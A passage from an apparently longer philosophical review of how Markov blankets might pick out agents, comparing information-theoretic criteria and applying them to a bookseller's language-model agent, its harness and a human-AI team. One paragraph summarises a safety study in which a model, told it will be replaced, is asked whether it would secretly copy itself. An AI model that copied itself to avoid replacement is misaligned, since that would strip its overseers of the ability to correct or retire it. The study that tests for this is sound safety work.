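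The score also depends on the family of models. Beck and Ramstead assumed linear rules of motion, so their method treats any nonlinear effect as noise, and a better model might reverse the ranking. The ELBO is only a bound, so one partition might also score higher than another because the approximation is closer for it. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that without new data the labels soon drift towards uniform uncertainty. They also acknowledge that nobody should rely on this version for prediction, which is awkward because the labels are supposed to be justified by how well they help people predict.

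The score also doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the agent. If the modeller gives *s* and *z* the same number of dimensions and roles, swapping "object" and "environment" throughout leaves the score unchanged. The score can therefore support drawing a boundary between the flame and the fuse, but not treating the flame rather than the fuse as the agent.

Finally, the simplest description depends on what someone recorded. If the data include only the five balls, it makes sense to divide them. In a recording of a whole desk, with a lamp, a telephone and somebody's hands, the simplest description might treat the cradle as one object.

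### How strong is the blanket?

Another approach is to ask how well each blanket separates its inside from its outside. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, defines the strength of a blanket as

strength = 1 − I(inside; outside | blanket) / I(inside; outside),

where I is mutual information. A strength of 1 means that the blanket accounts for all the dependence between inside and outside, and a strength of 0 means that it accounts for none.

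The three-variable system in which b drives x and y is a good test because it has no exact state blanket. The variable b has a strength of 0.65 as a blanket between x and y, while x has a strength of only 0.42 as a blanket between b and y. The measure therefore correctly ranks b first, without requiring anyone to decide how much dependence to tolerate. Changing a variable's units doesn't affect the result.

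But every exact blanket has a strength of 1, so if the chain of seven variables has exact blankets, all its candidates tie. The measure can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In Pearson's chemical simulation, the concentrations at the edge of a spot have a strength of 0.19, but the flux across the edge has one of −0.73. Possati notes that such values can occur, and his algorithm replaces them with a number just above zero. This keeps his later equations well behaved but hides that the flux is worse than no blanket.

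Possati maps how blanket strength varies from place to place and calls this measure blanket density. Around each point, the algorithm treats everything within a distance of 0.1 as inside, everything from there to 0.2 as the blanket, and the rest as outside. The map compares places, but comparing a small inside with a large one requires repeating the calculation with other radii. Possati accepts that the values depend on the observer and the scale, and regards blankets as heuristics.

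High density is not a sign of agency in his scheme. His agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they can learn more from their surroundings, and he claims that inference stops at a density of 1. That claim seems mistaken, because a strength of 1 means that the outside provides no information beyond what the blanket provides, and the blanket may still carry a great deal of information about the outside.

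### Fast inside, slow outside

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) suggests that differences in rates of change can reveal boundaries, because organisms typically change faster than their environments. This cannot be a general rule, since a cactus changes more slowly than the weather around it. De Vries's condition for combining agents suggests a better version, in which a group must settle internally faster than it and the rest of the world influence each other.

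Suppose that in a block of flats the air in each room reaches an even temperature within minutes, the rooms of a flat even out over hours, and the flats even out over days. An observer who checks every half-hour can give each room one temperature, and one who checks twice a day can do the same for each flat. Half a room, or two rooms from different flats, would make a poor unit at either rate. Separation of timescales therefore excludes many arbitrary choices of what a blanket encloses, but it leaves both the room and the flat as candidates. It also picks out some good units of description that are not agents, such as rooms.

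### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts with any system that someone has divided into two parts, X and Y. The active variable, A, is the simplest summary of X's past that keeps everything that helps predict Y's next state once Y's own past is known. The sensory variable, S, is the same kind of summary of Y's past, for predicting X. A and S together form the causal blanket. If X is a driver and Y is a car, A would include the position of the driver's hands and feet but not a song the driver is silently remembering.

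This construction needs no steady state, and it allows for memory. A person's memory of a distant house can still match the house when nothing the person now senses or does relates to it. A state blanket would rule this out, but Rosas and colleagues consider such memories an uncontroversial feature of cognition, so they look at how each part's past relates to the other's future.

They prove that every division into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling. But uniqueness for a given division does not help to choose the division. For this they offer a further quantity, the dependence that remains between the next states of X and Y for someone who knows both pasts:

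mismatch = I(next X; next Y | past of X, past of Y).

If the mismatch is zero, the causal blanket accounts for all the interaction between the parts, and describing them as an agent and its environment works perfectly. Suppose instead that two lamps are, at random each moment, either both on or both off. Neither lamp's past helps predict the other, so the causal blanket is empty, yet the mismatch is one bit. Rosas and colleagues explain that such a mismatch can come from measuring too rarely or from behaviour that belongs to the system as a whole.

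The mismatch has been presented as a way to identify the better candidates. It ranks divisions, but it will often produce ties. If each of the seven variables in the chain updates in steps from the previous values and its own independent noise, the next states of any two groups are independent once the past is known. All 63 ways of dividing the chain in two then have a mismatch of zero, including {1, 7} against the rest. The measure can reject a division that cuts through something tightly integrated, but it cannot choose among divisions that all have zero mismatch.

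### Predicting oneself

Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as a system that carries information from its own past into its future. For a system S in an environment E, they measure

autonomy = I(next S; present S)

non-closure = I(next S; present E | present S).

A good individual has high autonomy and low non-closure, which means that its own state predicts what it will do next and the environment adds little to that prediction. The search for individuals can start from any division of the variables into system and environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions for *n* variables.

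Autonomy alone does not single out one blanket. Krakauer and colleagues show that it never decreases when a system grows, so the whole always has the highest score or ties for it. They therefore propose expanding the system until a further addition no longer improves its prediction of its own future. They argue that adding metabolism to a description of an animal's motor system makes the animal more predictable, while adding a second animal's limbs probably would not.

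However, autonomy as the formula measures it can keep rising as we expand the system past that point. A metronome that ticks left and right has an autonomy of one bit. If we combine it with an animal on another continent, the pair has one bit more autonomy than the animal alone, because the larger system also predicts the metronome. The example of the second animal's limbs works only because it measures how well we can predict the *first* animal. Keeping that target fixed stops the expansion, but only by assuming which individual we are looking for.

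*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a stricter version to groups of species in simulated ecosystems. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. This test needs a score that can fall as a group grows, such as the fraction of uncertainty about the group's future that its present state removes. Suppose two unrelated systems are equally variable, and their present states remove 90 and 50 per cent of the uncertainty about their own futures. The figure for the pair is 70 per cent, so adding the second system to the first lowers the score.

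Several groups can pass this test in different parts of an ecosystem, and they may overlap. But if "any addition" includes several species at once, two nested groups can never both pass, because each would have to predict itself better than the other does. This version of the test rules out the nesting that Krakauer and colleagues wanted to keep. They expect individuality to come in degrees at many levels, with organelles inside cells and some cells, such as blood cells, more independent than others.

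There is also more than one kind of individuality. *The information theory of individuality*, which Krakauer and colleagues published in 2020, distinguishes an organismal form, which includes information that the system shares with its environment, from a colonial form, which includes information that only the two together provide. Suppose a system changes state whenever a coin in its environment lands heads, and otherwise stays as it is. Its present state alone doesn't help predict its next one, so its organismal individuality is zero. For someone who also knows how the coin landed, the present state determines the next one, so its colonial individuality is one bit. The scores are reversed for a system whose environment is an exact copy of it, if neither changes. Which of the two systems is more of an individual therefore depends on which form one measures.

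In a recent successor, *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) identifies individuals without averaging over many possible histories. The paper studies cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. An individual there has a lineage, a series of regions linked in two ways. Each region can be worked out from the one before or after it with only a few extra bits, and disturbing an earlier region affects later ones. Two exact copies contain the same information, but they count as separate if disturbing one does not affect the other. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can have identical histories but contain different individuals. Any ranking based only on recorded histories, such as those of Beck and Ramstead or Krakauer and colleagues, would have to treat the two systems alike.

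The number of extra bits to allow is a threshold, which is hard to justify in other approaches. Doubrovinski instead measures how wide a range of thresholds a division survives. For example, under a rule that depends on whether an odd or even number of neighbouring cells are on, a square parent with sides of *q* cells splits into four separate individuals by step *q*, and the split holds over a range of thresholds that grows in proportion to *q*². This grades individuals without an arbitrary cut-off. The result is a nested structure with some preferred scales, so the method does not choose a single boundary. It also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can compute in general.

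The candidates differ in what somebody has to supply and in what they give back:

| Principle | What someone must choose first | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| simplicity | the recording and the family of models | one best partition among those tried, without nesting |
| blanket strength | the inside and its blanket | a graded ranking, with ties between exact blankets |
| separation of timescales | the variables and how large a gap counts | several local winners, often nested |
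| causal blankets | a division into two parts | one blanket for each division, and a graded ranking of divisions with many ties |
| autonomy | the variables, the time step and the form of individuality | a graded ranking with the whole system at the top |
| autonomy as a fraction | the same | several local winners, none inside another |
| persistence across thresholds | the cells and the possible interventions | graded individuals in a nested structure |

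### Could the free energy principle borrow a tie-breaker?

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, adds a rule that there can be only one winner. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) explains how the theory works. It first measures how much the present state of a system and its parts narrows down the system's past and future. It then cuts the system in two in every possible way and finds the cut that makes the least difference. The size of that difference is Φ, the system's integrated information. If a system consists of two unconnected halves, cutting between them changes nothing, so Φ is zero.

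Many overlapping systems can have a positive Φ. A brain integrates information, and so does a brain together with its body. The theory therefore includes an exclusion postulate, under which each element can belong to only one conscious system at a time, the one with the highest Φ. Kearney explains that, on this view, the mind is in some region of the brain because that region integrates more information than the brain and body do together. The time step is likewise the one that gives the highest rate of integration.

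Kearney describes the winner in one place as the *global* maximum of Φ and in another as a *local* maximum, a system with a higher Φ than any system that shares elements with it. The local definition allows two people to be conscious at once, but it can also produce odd results. Suppose {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} have Φ values of 5, 4 and 3, and no other system scores above zero. Then {1, 2} wins, and {3, 4} loses to {2, 3}, even though {2, 3} has itself lost to {1, 2} and {3, 4} shares no elements with {1, 2}. If two overlapping systems tie for the highest value, neither wins.

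Exclusion selects only the highest-ranked candidate, so in principle one could apply it to any of the scores above. Kearney's work may seem to offer a reason to do so, because it connects integrated information theory with the free energy principle through *maximum caliber*, a method for choosing the probability distribution over a system's possible histories that assumes least beyond some known constraints. Kearney shows that the measures of cause and effect in the theory's third version compare a system's actual state with a maximum-caliber baseline. Other researchers had already shown that, under certain conditions, minimising free energy is equivalent to a problem of the same family.

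The shared mathematics covers how to measure information and what happens when a system is cut. Exclusion is an axiom of integrated information theory, and Kearney does not derive it. Kearney proves only the part about integrated information theory and leaves the connection to active inference for further research.

The two theories also have different reasons for looking for a boundary. Integrated information theory starts from experience, and if each of us has one experience with definite limits, it makes sense to look for one physical system that matches it. The free energy principle starts from physical systems and makes no claim of its own about consciousness. Nothing in it implies that a liver cell stops being a unit because the liver is one. If its defenders added exclusion for every kind of agent, they would have to give up the nested agents they present as one of its strengths.

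They could borrow the rule for conscious subjects only. This would avoid the conclusion that two subjects are in pain when Otto has toothache, and it would keep the nesting of cells, organs and organisms. But they would still need a score to rank the blankets. If they used Φ, they would just be adopting integrated information theory's own answer. Blankets often tie on strength, and simplicity does not determine which side of a boundary the subject is on.

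A winner-takes-all rule also magnifies small differences. If Otto scored 10 and Otto with his notebook scored 10.1, only the larger system would be a subject. Tearing a page out of the notebook might then make Otto a subject on his own again.

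## Do a model's weights, a model with its harness and a human-AI team each have a blanket?

Suppose a bookseller has an AI agent that checks every hour whether a distributor has a certain novel in stock, and orders ten copies when it does. A language model on a company's servers writes each request. A harness, the software around the model, runs on the bookseller's laptop, where it carries out the requests and stores the results. "The agent" could mean the model, the model with its harness, or the model, harness and bookseller together. One can draw a Markov blanket around each, but some of these blankets exist for reasons that have little to do with agency.

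### One cycle of the agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) sets out how such a model can act on its surroundings. For the bookseller's agent, one cycle looks like this:

1. The harness cuts or summarises its stored history to make the context, which is the text the model receives.
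2. The model computes its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, from the context and the weights.
3. The software draws a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the computation until the output is complete.
4. A parser extracts a command from the output, such as a search of the distributor's catalogue. Any reasoning in the rest of the output has no direct effect on the distributor.
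5. The harness runs the command and stores the result in its memory, and the cycle begins again.

The main loop is therefore

world → tool result → memory → context → activations → output → tool call → world.

The weights also have an arrow to the activations. The bookseller's messages enter through the memory, and replies leave through the output. As the inside grows, the same parts change roles:

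| Part | Inside: running model | Inside: model with harness | Inside: team |
|---|---|---|---|
| activations | internal | internal | internal |
| context | sensory | internal | internal |
| output | active | internal | internal |
| harness memory | external | internal | internal |
| tool calls | external | active | active |
| tool results | external | sensory | sensory |
| bookseller's messages | external | sensory | internal |
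| replies to the bookseller | external | active | internal |
| bookseller's thoughts | external | external | internal |
| what the bookseller sees and does in the shop | external | external | sensory and active |
| distributor and customers | external | external | external |

The weights are not in the table because they stay the same while the agent works.

### Weights that never change

A blanket concerns what one variable reveals about another, and a constant has nothing left to reveal. If the weights W always have the value w, then

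P(W = w | anything else) = P(W = w) = 1.

The weights are independent of the rest of the world without conditioning on anything, so the empty set is their blanket. The same is true of the price printed on the novel's cover. Possati's measure of blanket strength is undefined here because it would divide zero by zero.

Despite this independence, the weights contain information about the world. A model with these weights can name the capital of France, for example. This information doesn't show up in the calculation, which covers only situations where the weights are the same. To detect it, an observer would have to compare this model with others that training on different texts might have produced.

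The weights also become a variable for someone who doesn't know which model is running. Suppose the company sends each customer's requests to one of two models, chosen at random. The weights may still be a constant for the company's engineers, but for the bookseller each reply is evidence about which set of weights produced it. By Pearl's rule, the blanket of the weights then consists of the activations they help to produce and the contexts that also help to produce those activations.

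During training, the weights vary for everyone. A simple training step is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(old weights, batch),

where the batch is a sample of training text and the gradient is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. If the engineers' settings are fixed, the world affects the weights only through the batches, which therefore act as sensory states. Once training stops, the weights respond to nothing until it resumes.

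*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a model in use to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The model retains no trace of what it processes, but its outputs return to it as part of its input.

### The running model

The running computation looks more like Friston's loop between sensing and acting. The distributor's stock affects the activations only through the context, and the activations affect the stock only through the output. The output also enters the context directly, which Friston's rules allow.

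However, this blanket turns out to be nearly as trivial as that of the weights. With fixed weights, the activations *h* are a function of the context *c*. Apart from small rounding differences, an observer who knows *c* could calculate *h* exactly, so

P(h | c, anything else) = P(h | c).

The output isn't even needed, because the context alone screens off the activations from everything else.

This argument applies to any deterministic software module once all its inputs are given, whether or not the module involves language or inference. A pocket calculator's state depends only on the keys pressed, so the key presses screen it off from the shop, the customer and the reason for the sum. A single layer of the network also qualifies, given the numbers it receives from the layer before. In a network with 60 layers, all 1,830 unbroken stretches of one or more layers qualify.

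Random sampling makes the case slightly less trivial. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines a language model as a stochastic function that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs and then samples one. If we count the sampled output as internal, the context is no longer enough to screen off the inside, because a later tool call is evidence about what that output was. The blanket must then also include whatever the output directly affects. But a program that simulates a die roll and prints the result has the same structure, and few people would call it an agent.

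Barandiaran and Almendros raise the related difficulty of saying what "the system" is in a language model. It might be the input as it passes through the network, the operations that transform that input, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. A blanket doesn't help to choose among these, since each can have one.

### Adding the harness

When the harness's memory is counted as internal, the blanket consists of tool calls, tool results, and the messages between the agent and the bookseller. This blanket is less trivial because it can fail to separate the inside from the outside.

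Suppose the novel is equally likely to be in or out of stock at first, its status changes each hour with probability 0.1, and the catalogue is wrong one time in five. If the latest search result is "in stock", the probability that the novel is in stock is 0.80 given that result alone. But the agent's memory also contains the previous result. The probability rises to 0.92 if that result was also "in stock" and falls to 0.58 if it was "out of stock". An observer who knows only the latest result can therefore learn more about the distributor's stock from the agent's memory, so the present tool call and result are not a state blanket.

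An observer who has the whole record of calls, results and messages learns nothing more from the memory, so the agent has a path blanket. The running model doesn't need one because its current context contains everything that could affect the activations.

An engineer can decide how much of an agent's record continues to affect what it does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that searches for evidence about a future event and keeps a running summary, with a probability for the event. The standard version also keeps all its earlier search results and reasoning. A variant keeps only its starting material, the latest summary, and its newest action and observation. Someone who knows what the variant kept can't predict its next step any better by also knowing the older search results. This is true even if the summary is poor, because the variant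 has deleted those results. In the standard version, the older results may still improve the prediction because the agent still has them.

The boundary is also incomplete if information can reach the agent without passing through a tool result or a message. This can happen when a colleague corrects the agent's memory file from another computer, or when the harness adds the current time to every context. These routes then need to be added to the blanket, which is easier in software than in a cell because engineers can inspect the code through which information enters.

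### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who study language-model agents have different ways of separating the agent from its environment. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models, each in two scaffolds (harnesses), on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. They describe the agent as a composite policy, in which the model chooses tokens and the scaffold manages prompts and memory and routes tool calls. "Tools are part of the environment, not the agent," they write. They also count the code that scores the answers as part of the environment.

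They then estimated what explained the agents' success. Reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions for each model and domain, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5 per cent. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The two scaffolds were also fairly similar, differing mainly in how the model expressed its actions. The environment gave every agent the same tools, so the estimate for scaffolds excludes any benefit from providing better ones.

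In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) define the harness as the fixed part of the agent that is not weights, including the system prompt, the tools, the code that routes tool calls and the code that extracts answers. They also list the grader, which scores the answers, as part of the agent, while Ríos-García and colleagues place scoring in the environment. Shortly afterwards, they use "task-specific agent" to mean only the scaffold.

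In their experiments, the harness made a large difference. One test was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. With the weights fixed, repeated revisions of the harness raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50.0 per cent. Training the weights then raised it to 70.1 per cent. The revised harness relied on a conventional text classifier. A researcher who counts tools as part of the environment might say that the same agent had been given a better tool. The two studies also used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows how much the harness matters in general.

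In this system, another language model revises the harness between runs and decides when to train the weights instead. The harness and the weights stay fixed during a run but can change over the experiment. An observer of the whole experiment could therefore draw a non-trivial blanket around the weights, but an observer of a single run could not.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, warn against inferring an agent's behaviour from the answers of the bare model. In their example, a model reads a few sentences in a questionnaire saying that a new version will replace it tomorrow, then answers whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would receive a stream of lunch plans, emails, policy documents and file listings, and would have to pick out the relevant facts. It could also run commands, rather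 than only choose an answer as the model does.

They argue that the two cases differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing, but acknowledge that whether the answers generalise is still an open empirical question. For the bookseller's agent, such a questionnaire records contexts and outputs, which form the blanket of the running model. A claim about how the agent will behave concerns its tool calls, which are part of a different blanket.

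Replacing the model also raises a question about identity. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a harness for running scientific simulations that supplies expert knowledge and working instructions as text, without further training. Its users can therefore switch to another provider's model. If the bookseller did this, the agent would keep its memory, tools and boundary, even though all the weights had changed. Whether this would be a new agent or the old one with a new part depends on whether we identify the agent with its model or its harness.

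In an earlier robotics study, *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024), moving the boundary changed what a system could do. Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues observed that the division between agent and environment "has been left to researchers", who usually treat the robot as the agent. They worked with two robot arms and an object that had to reach a target. In the usual version, the environment covered only what the main arm could reach. When the target moved out of that arm's reach, the program chose actions with no consistent pattern.

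In their alternative, no entity counted as the agent, and both arms were part of the environment. With this version, the main arm carried the object to a point between the two arms, and the other arm placed it on the target. Esaki and colleagues attribute the improvement to starting from the environment. But the new version also included positions and movements that the old one had left out, and the added variables could explain the improvement. One could equally say the new version treats the two arms as a single agent.

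### The bookseller and the agent as a team

In *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference*, Maier (2025) considers people and computers as interacting active inference agents, with Markov blankets as the interfaces between them. In this view, the messages between the bookseller and the AI agent lie between two separate sets of internal states. To treat the two as one larger agent, we put both sets of internal states, and the messages between them, inside a single blanket. This works under de Vries's three conditions: the partners interact only through their blankets and shared surroundings, each partner settles quickly internally, and the pair has a steady state.

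The first case is a five-message chat in which the bookseller asks how to remove a coffee stain from a dust jacket. The partners affect each other only through the text, so the first condition is probably met. The second is doubtful because, although the model finishes its computation before each reply appears, the bookseller may still be working out what one answer means when the next arrives. The chat also has no steady state, since it ends after a few minutes.

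A team that has managed the shop's stock for a year is a better candidate. If the agent runs hundreds of searches overnight and the bookseller reviews the orders each morning, each partner has time to settle between exchanges. A few slow variables, such as the size of a typical order or how often the bookseller overrules the agent, might then describe the team quite well.

But other conditions become harder to meet. The bookseller might edit the agent's memory file directly. The agent would then lose its own boundary, as robots do when they read each other's memory, but the pair would keep its boundary. A more serious problem for the pair is that the company running the model can replace the weights or change the model's instructions without anything passing through the agent's tool results or the bookseller's eyes. The weights are therefore not constant over a year. We could add the company's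 updates to the blanket, but part of the team's boundary would then lie inside the company.

The steady state is also uncertain:

| Condition | Five-message chat | Year-long team |
|---|---|---|
| contact only through blankets and shared surroundings | probably met | doubtful if either partner can edit the other's memory |
| each partner settles before the other affects it | doubtful for the person | plausible if they exchange work daily |
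| a steady state for the pair | not met | doubtful if the person or the model keeps changing |

Noller (2025) argues in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* that people and language models shape each other through repeated feedback, which alters people's preferences and institutions. If so, the partners become more closely connected over time, but their usual condition keeps changing. The pair could still have a path blanket, which doesn't require a steady state.

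Philosophers have other reasons for treating a person and a language model as one system. Noller describes language models as part of extended human agency and rejects the choice between calling them mere tools and calling them quasi-subjects. Barandiaran and Almendros use the term "midtended" agency for cases in which the person and model together come closer to producing an intention than to carrying one out. For example, a writer might accept a suggested end to a sentence before deciding how it should end. Both arguments concern what the person and the model each contribute to a purpose. Conditional independence doesn't measure that, so neither argument depends on finding a blanket.

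Noller also discusses critics who think accounts of extended minds make the relationship sound too harmonious. Haraldsen, for instance, points out that companies design many digital systems to serve their own interests, which may conflict with their users'. The bookseller's agent might favour distributors who pay its maker. The pair would still have a boundary around it, but not a single set of preferences.

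### Are language models active inference agents?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) made an early attempt to apply active inference to language models in *Predictive Minds*. They argued that a model's outputs can serve as active states, in reply to others who had called language models passive because they learn from text without acting on the world. People publish the text that models produce, carry out plans that models suggest, and feed the outputs into other software. Some of the results end up on the internet, where they may enter the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues treated this training text as the sensory states.

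The loop was open or very slow because developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues named several ways it might close, from training on web pages that contain a model's own text to updating the weights continuously during use. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more agent-like, and that the models might learn to change the world to fit their predictions.

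Three years later, agents such as the bookseller's see the results of their actions within seconds, when a tool result enters the context. Kulveit and colleagues had noted that web search and learning from the context could provide a minimal version of this feedback. But this fast loop changes the context, not the weights. The loop in their main argument passes through training, so its inside is a succession of models rather than one running model. SIA comes closer to that loop because it records an agent's attempts at a task and can use their scores to train the weights.

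Training is clearly connected to the quantities in active inference. In the basic stage of training, the error for each token is its surprisal, and training lowers the average. After training, a surprising search result changes the model's activations but not its weights. An observer could describe the new activations as an updated guess about the distributor's stock.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust that description. De Vries notes that a system's dynamics don't force anyone to interpret its internal states as beliefs about the outside, and that more than one such interpretation is possible. For artificial agents, the interpretation is a design decision. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) goes further and argues that, on its reading of active inference, even the brain neither contains nor is a generative model. Unlike the brain, a language model explicitly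 calculates probabilities for text. But a probability for the words "in stock" is not the same as a probability that the book is on the shelf, especially if the catalogue is often wrong.

Some researchers build active inference around a language model instead of looking for it inside. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a chat system that treats the user's state as hidden, updates an estimate of it with each message, and uses expected free energy to choose a reply. The designers wrote the active inference procedure themselves, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. But the claim that the system performs active inference applies to the system as a whole, and would not hold for the language model without that procedure.

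In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) also treats the language model as a component. Wen argues that current AI systems cannot form and revise their own objectives as circumstances change, and proposes using a language model as the world model in an active inference system. In one example, a laboratory assistant told to finish a test efficiently detects that the mixture has become acidic. A system that pursues only speed might pour in a strong base and splash it. Wen's system would also prefer to avoid spills, so it would measure the acidity and then add the base slowly.

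Wen presents these preferences as intrinsic to the system, but in the example somebody has to supply the preference against spills. Active inference may provide a better way to weigh such a preference against the need for information, though it doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

Barandiaran and Almendros set a stricter standard, taken from enactive theories of mind. An agent must produce and maintain itself, its norms must arise from what it needs to survive, and it must be the source of its interaction with the environment. In their view, language models fail the first condition because they don't maintain themselves, and the second because engineers set their measure of success. They partly fail the third because prompts drive their behaviour, though a harness can make them less reactive by letting earlier outputs shape later ones. Including the harness within the boundary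 therefore helps with the third condition but does little for the other two, since the harness doesn't repair its own hardware or need its work to succeed in order to survive.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary and which standard one applies. Fixed weights are not an active inference agent, because nothing about them changes. A model with a harness has the required loop between sensing and acting, so one can describe it as an active inference agent, just as one can an engine with a governor. Showing that it is adaptive, meaning that it compares the expected results of different actions, requires separate evidence about how it chooses.

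### Has anyone measured such a blanket?

No published study appears to have measured a Markov blanket on a running language-model agent. The blankets in this section follow from how engineers design such systems or from assumptions about a simplified graph.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of agents' actions to estimate their empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. Its description of the agent includes the model and a prompt, which may contain memories and earlier reasoning. The study assumes a boundary between agent and environment, so it cannot test whether that boundary is in the right place.

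*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) measures how agents move between states. In one experiment, an agent moved from word to word in chains of ten steps. A system has detailed balance if it moves between any two states equally often in each direction, as systems at equilibrium do. These measurements are relevant to whether an agent has a steady state and, if so, what kind. But the study doesn't divide the states into internal, external and blanket states.

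A direct test seems feasible. An experimenter could record every message, tool call and tool result while the bookseller's agent works, then run the harness again with the same random draws. The harness would receive the recorded results while the experimenter changed other things in the world, such as the clock or the distributor's stock. If the agent's memory or its next request differed, something outside must have affected the inside by a route that wasn't recorded.

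Ríos-García and colleagues have used part of this method for another purpose. They replayed partial records of an agent's earlier runs, including tool calls and results, and let the agent continue to see whether it performed better. Passing the full test would show that the proposed blanket was complete for the changes the experimenter tried. But a calculator with a complete record of its key presses would pass too, so the result would not show that the agent was the best unit to study.

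### Tool or agent?

People often argue about whether an AI system is a tool or an agent without saying where the system's boundary is. A file of weights on a disk does nothing by itself, but the same weights in a harness can search a catalogue and place orders. Someone who says the model is only a tool and someone who says the bookseller has an agent may both be right, because they are talking about different things. Either claim is incomplete until the speaker specifies the boundary, including whether the memory, the tools and the person giving instructions are inside it.

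Naming the boundary still doesn't establish that anything inside it has goals. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) criticises active inference for using words such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "curiosity", which encourage researchers to attribute human-like psychology to a system because their model contains it. The criticism applies especially to software, where blankets are so easy to find that even a layer of a neural network, which we wouldn't normally describe as having goals, has one.

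Suppose the bookseller's agent orders 500 copies by mistake. An investigator can use the agent's blanket to list everything that passed between it and the outside, which may reveal where the number came from. To find out whether the agent was pursuing a goal, the investigator would need to change the circumstances. If the usual distributor closed and the agent looked for another one without being told to, that would be some evidence that its goal was to get copies of the novel. The investigator would then have to find out whether the model, a rule in the harness or an old message from the bookseller was responsible.
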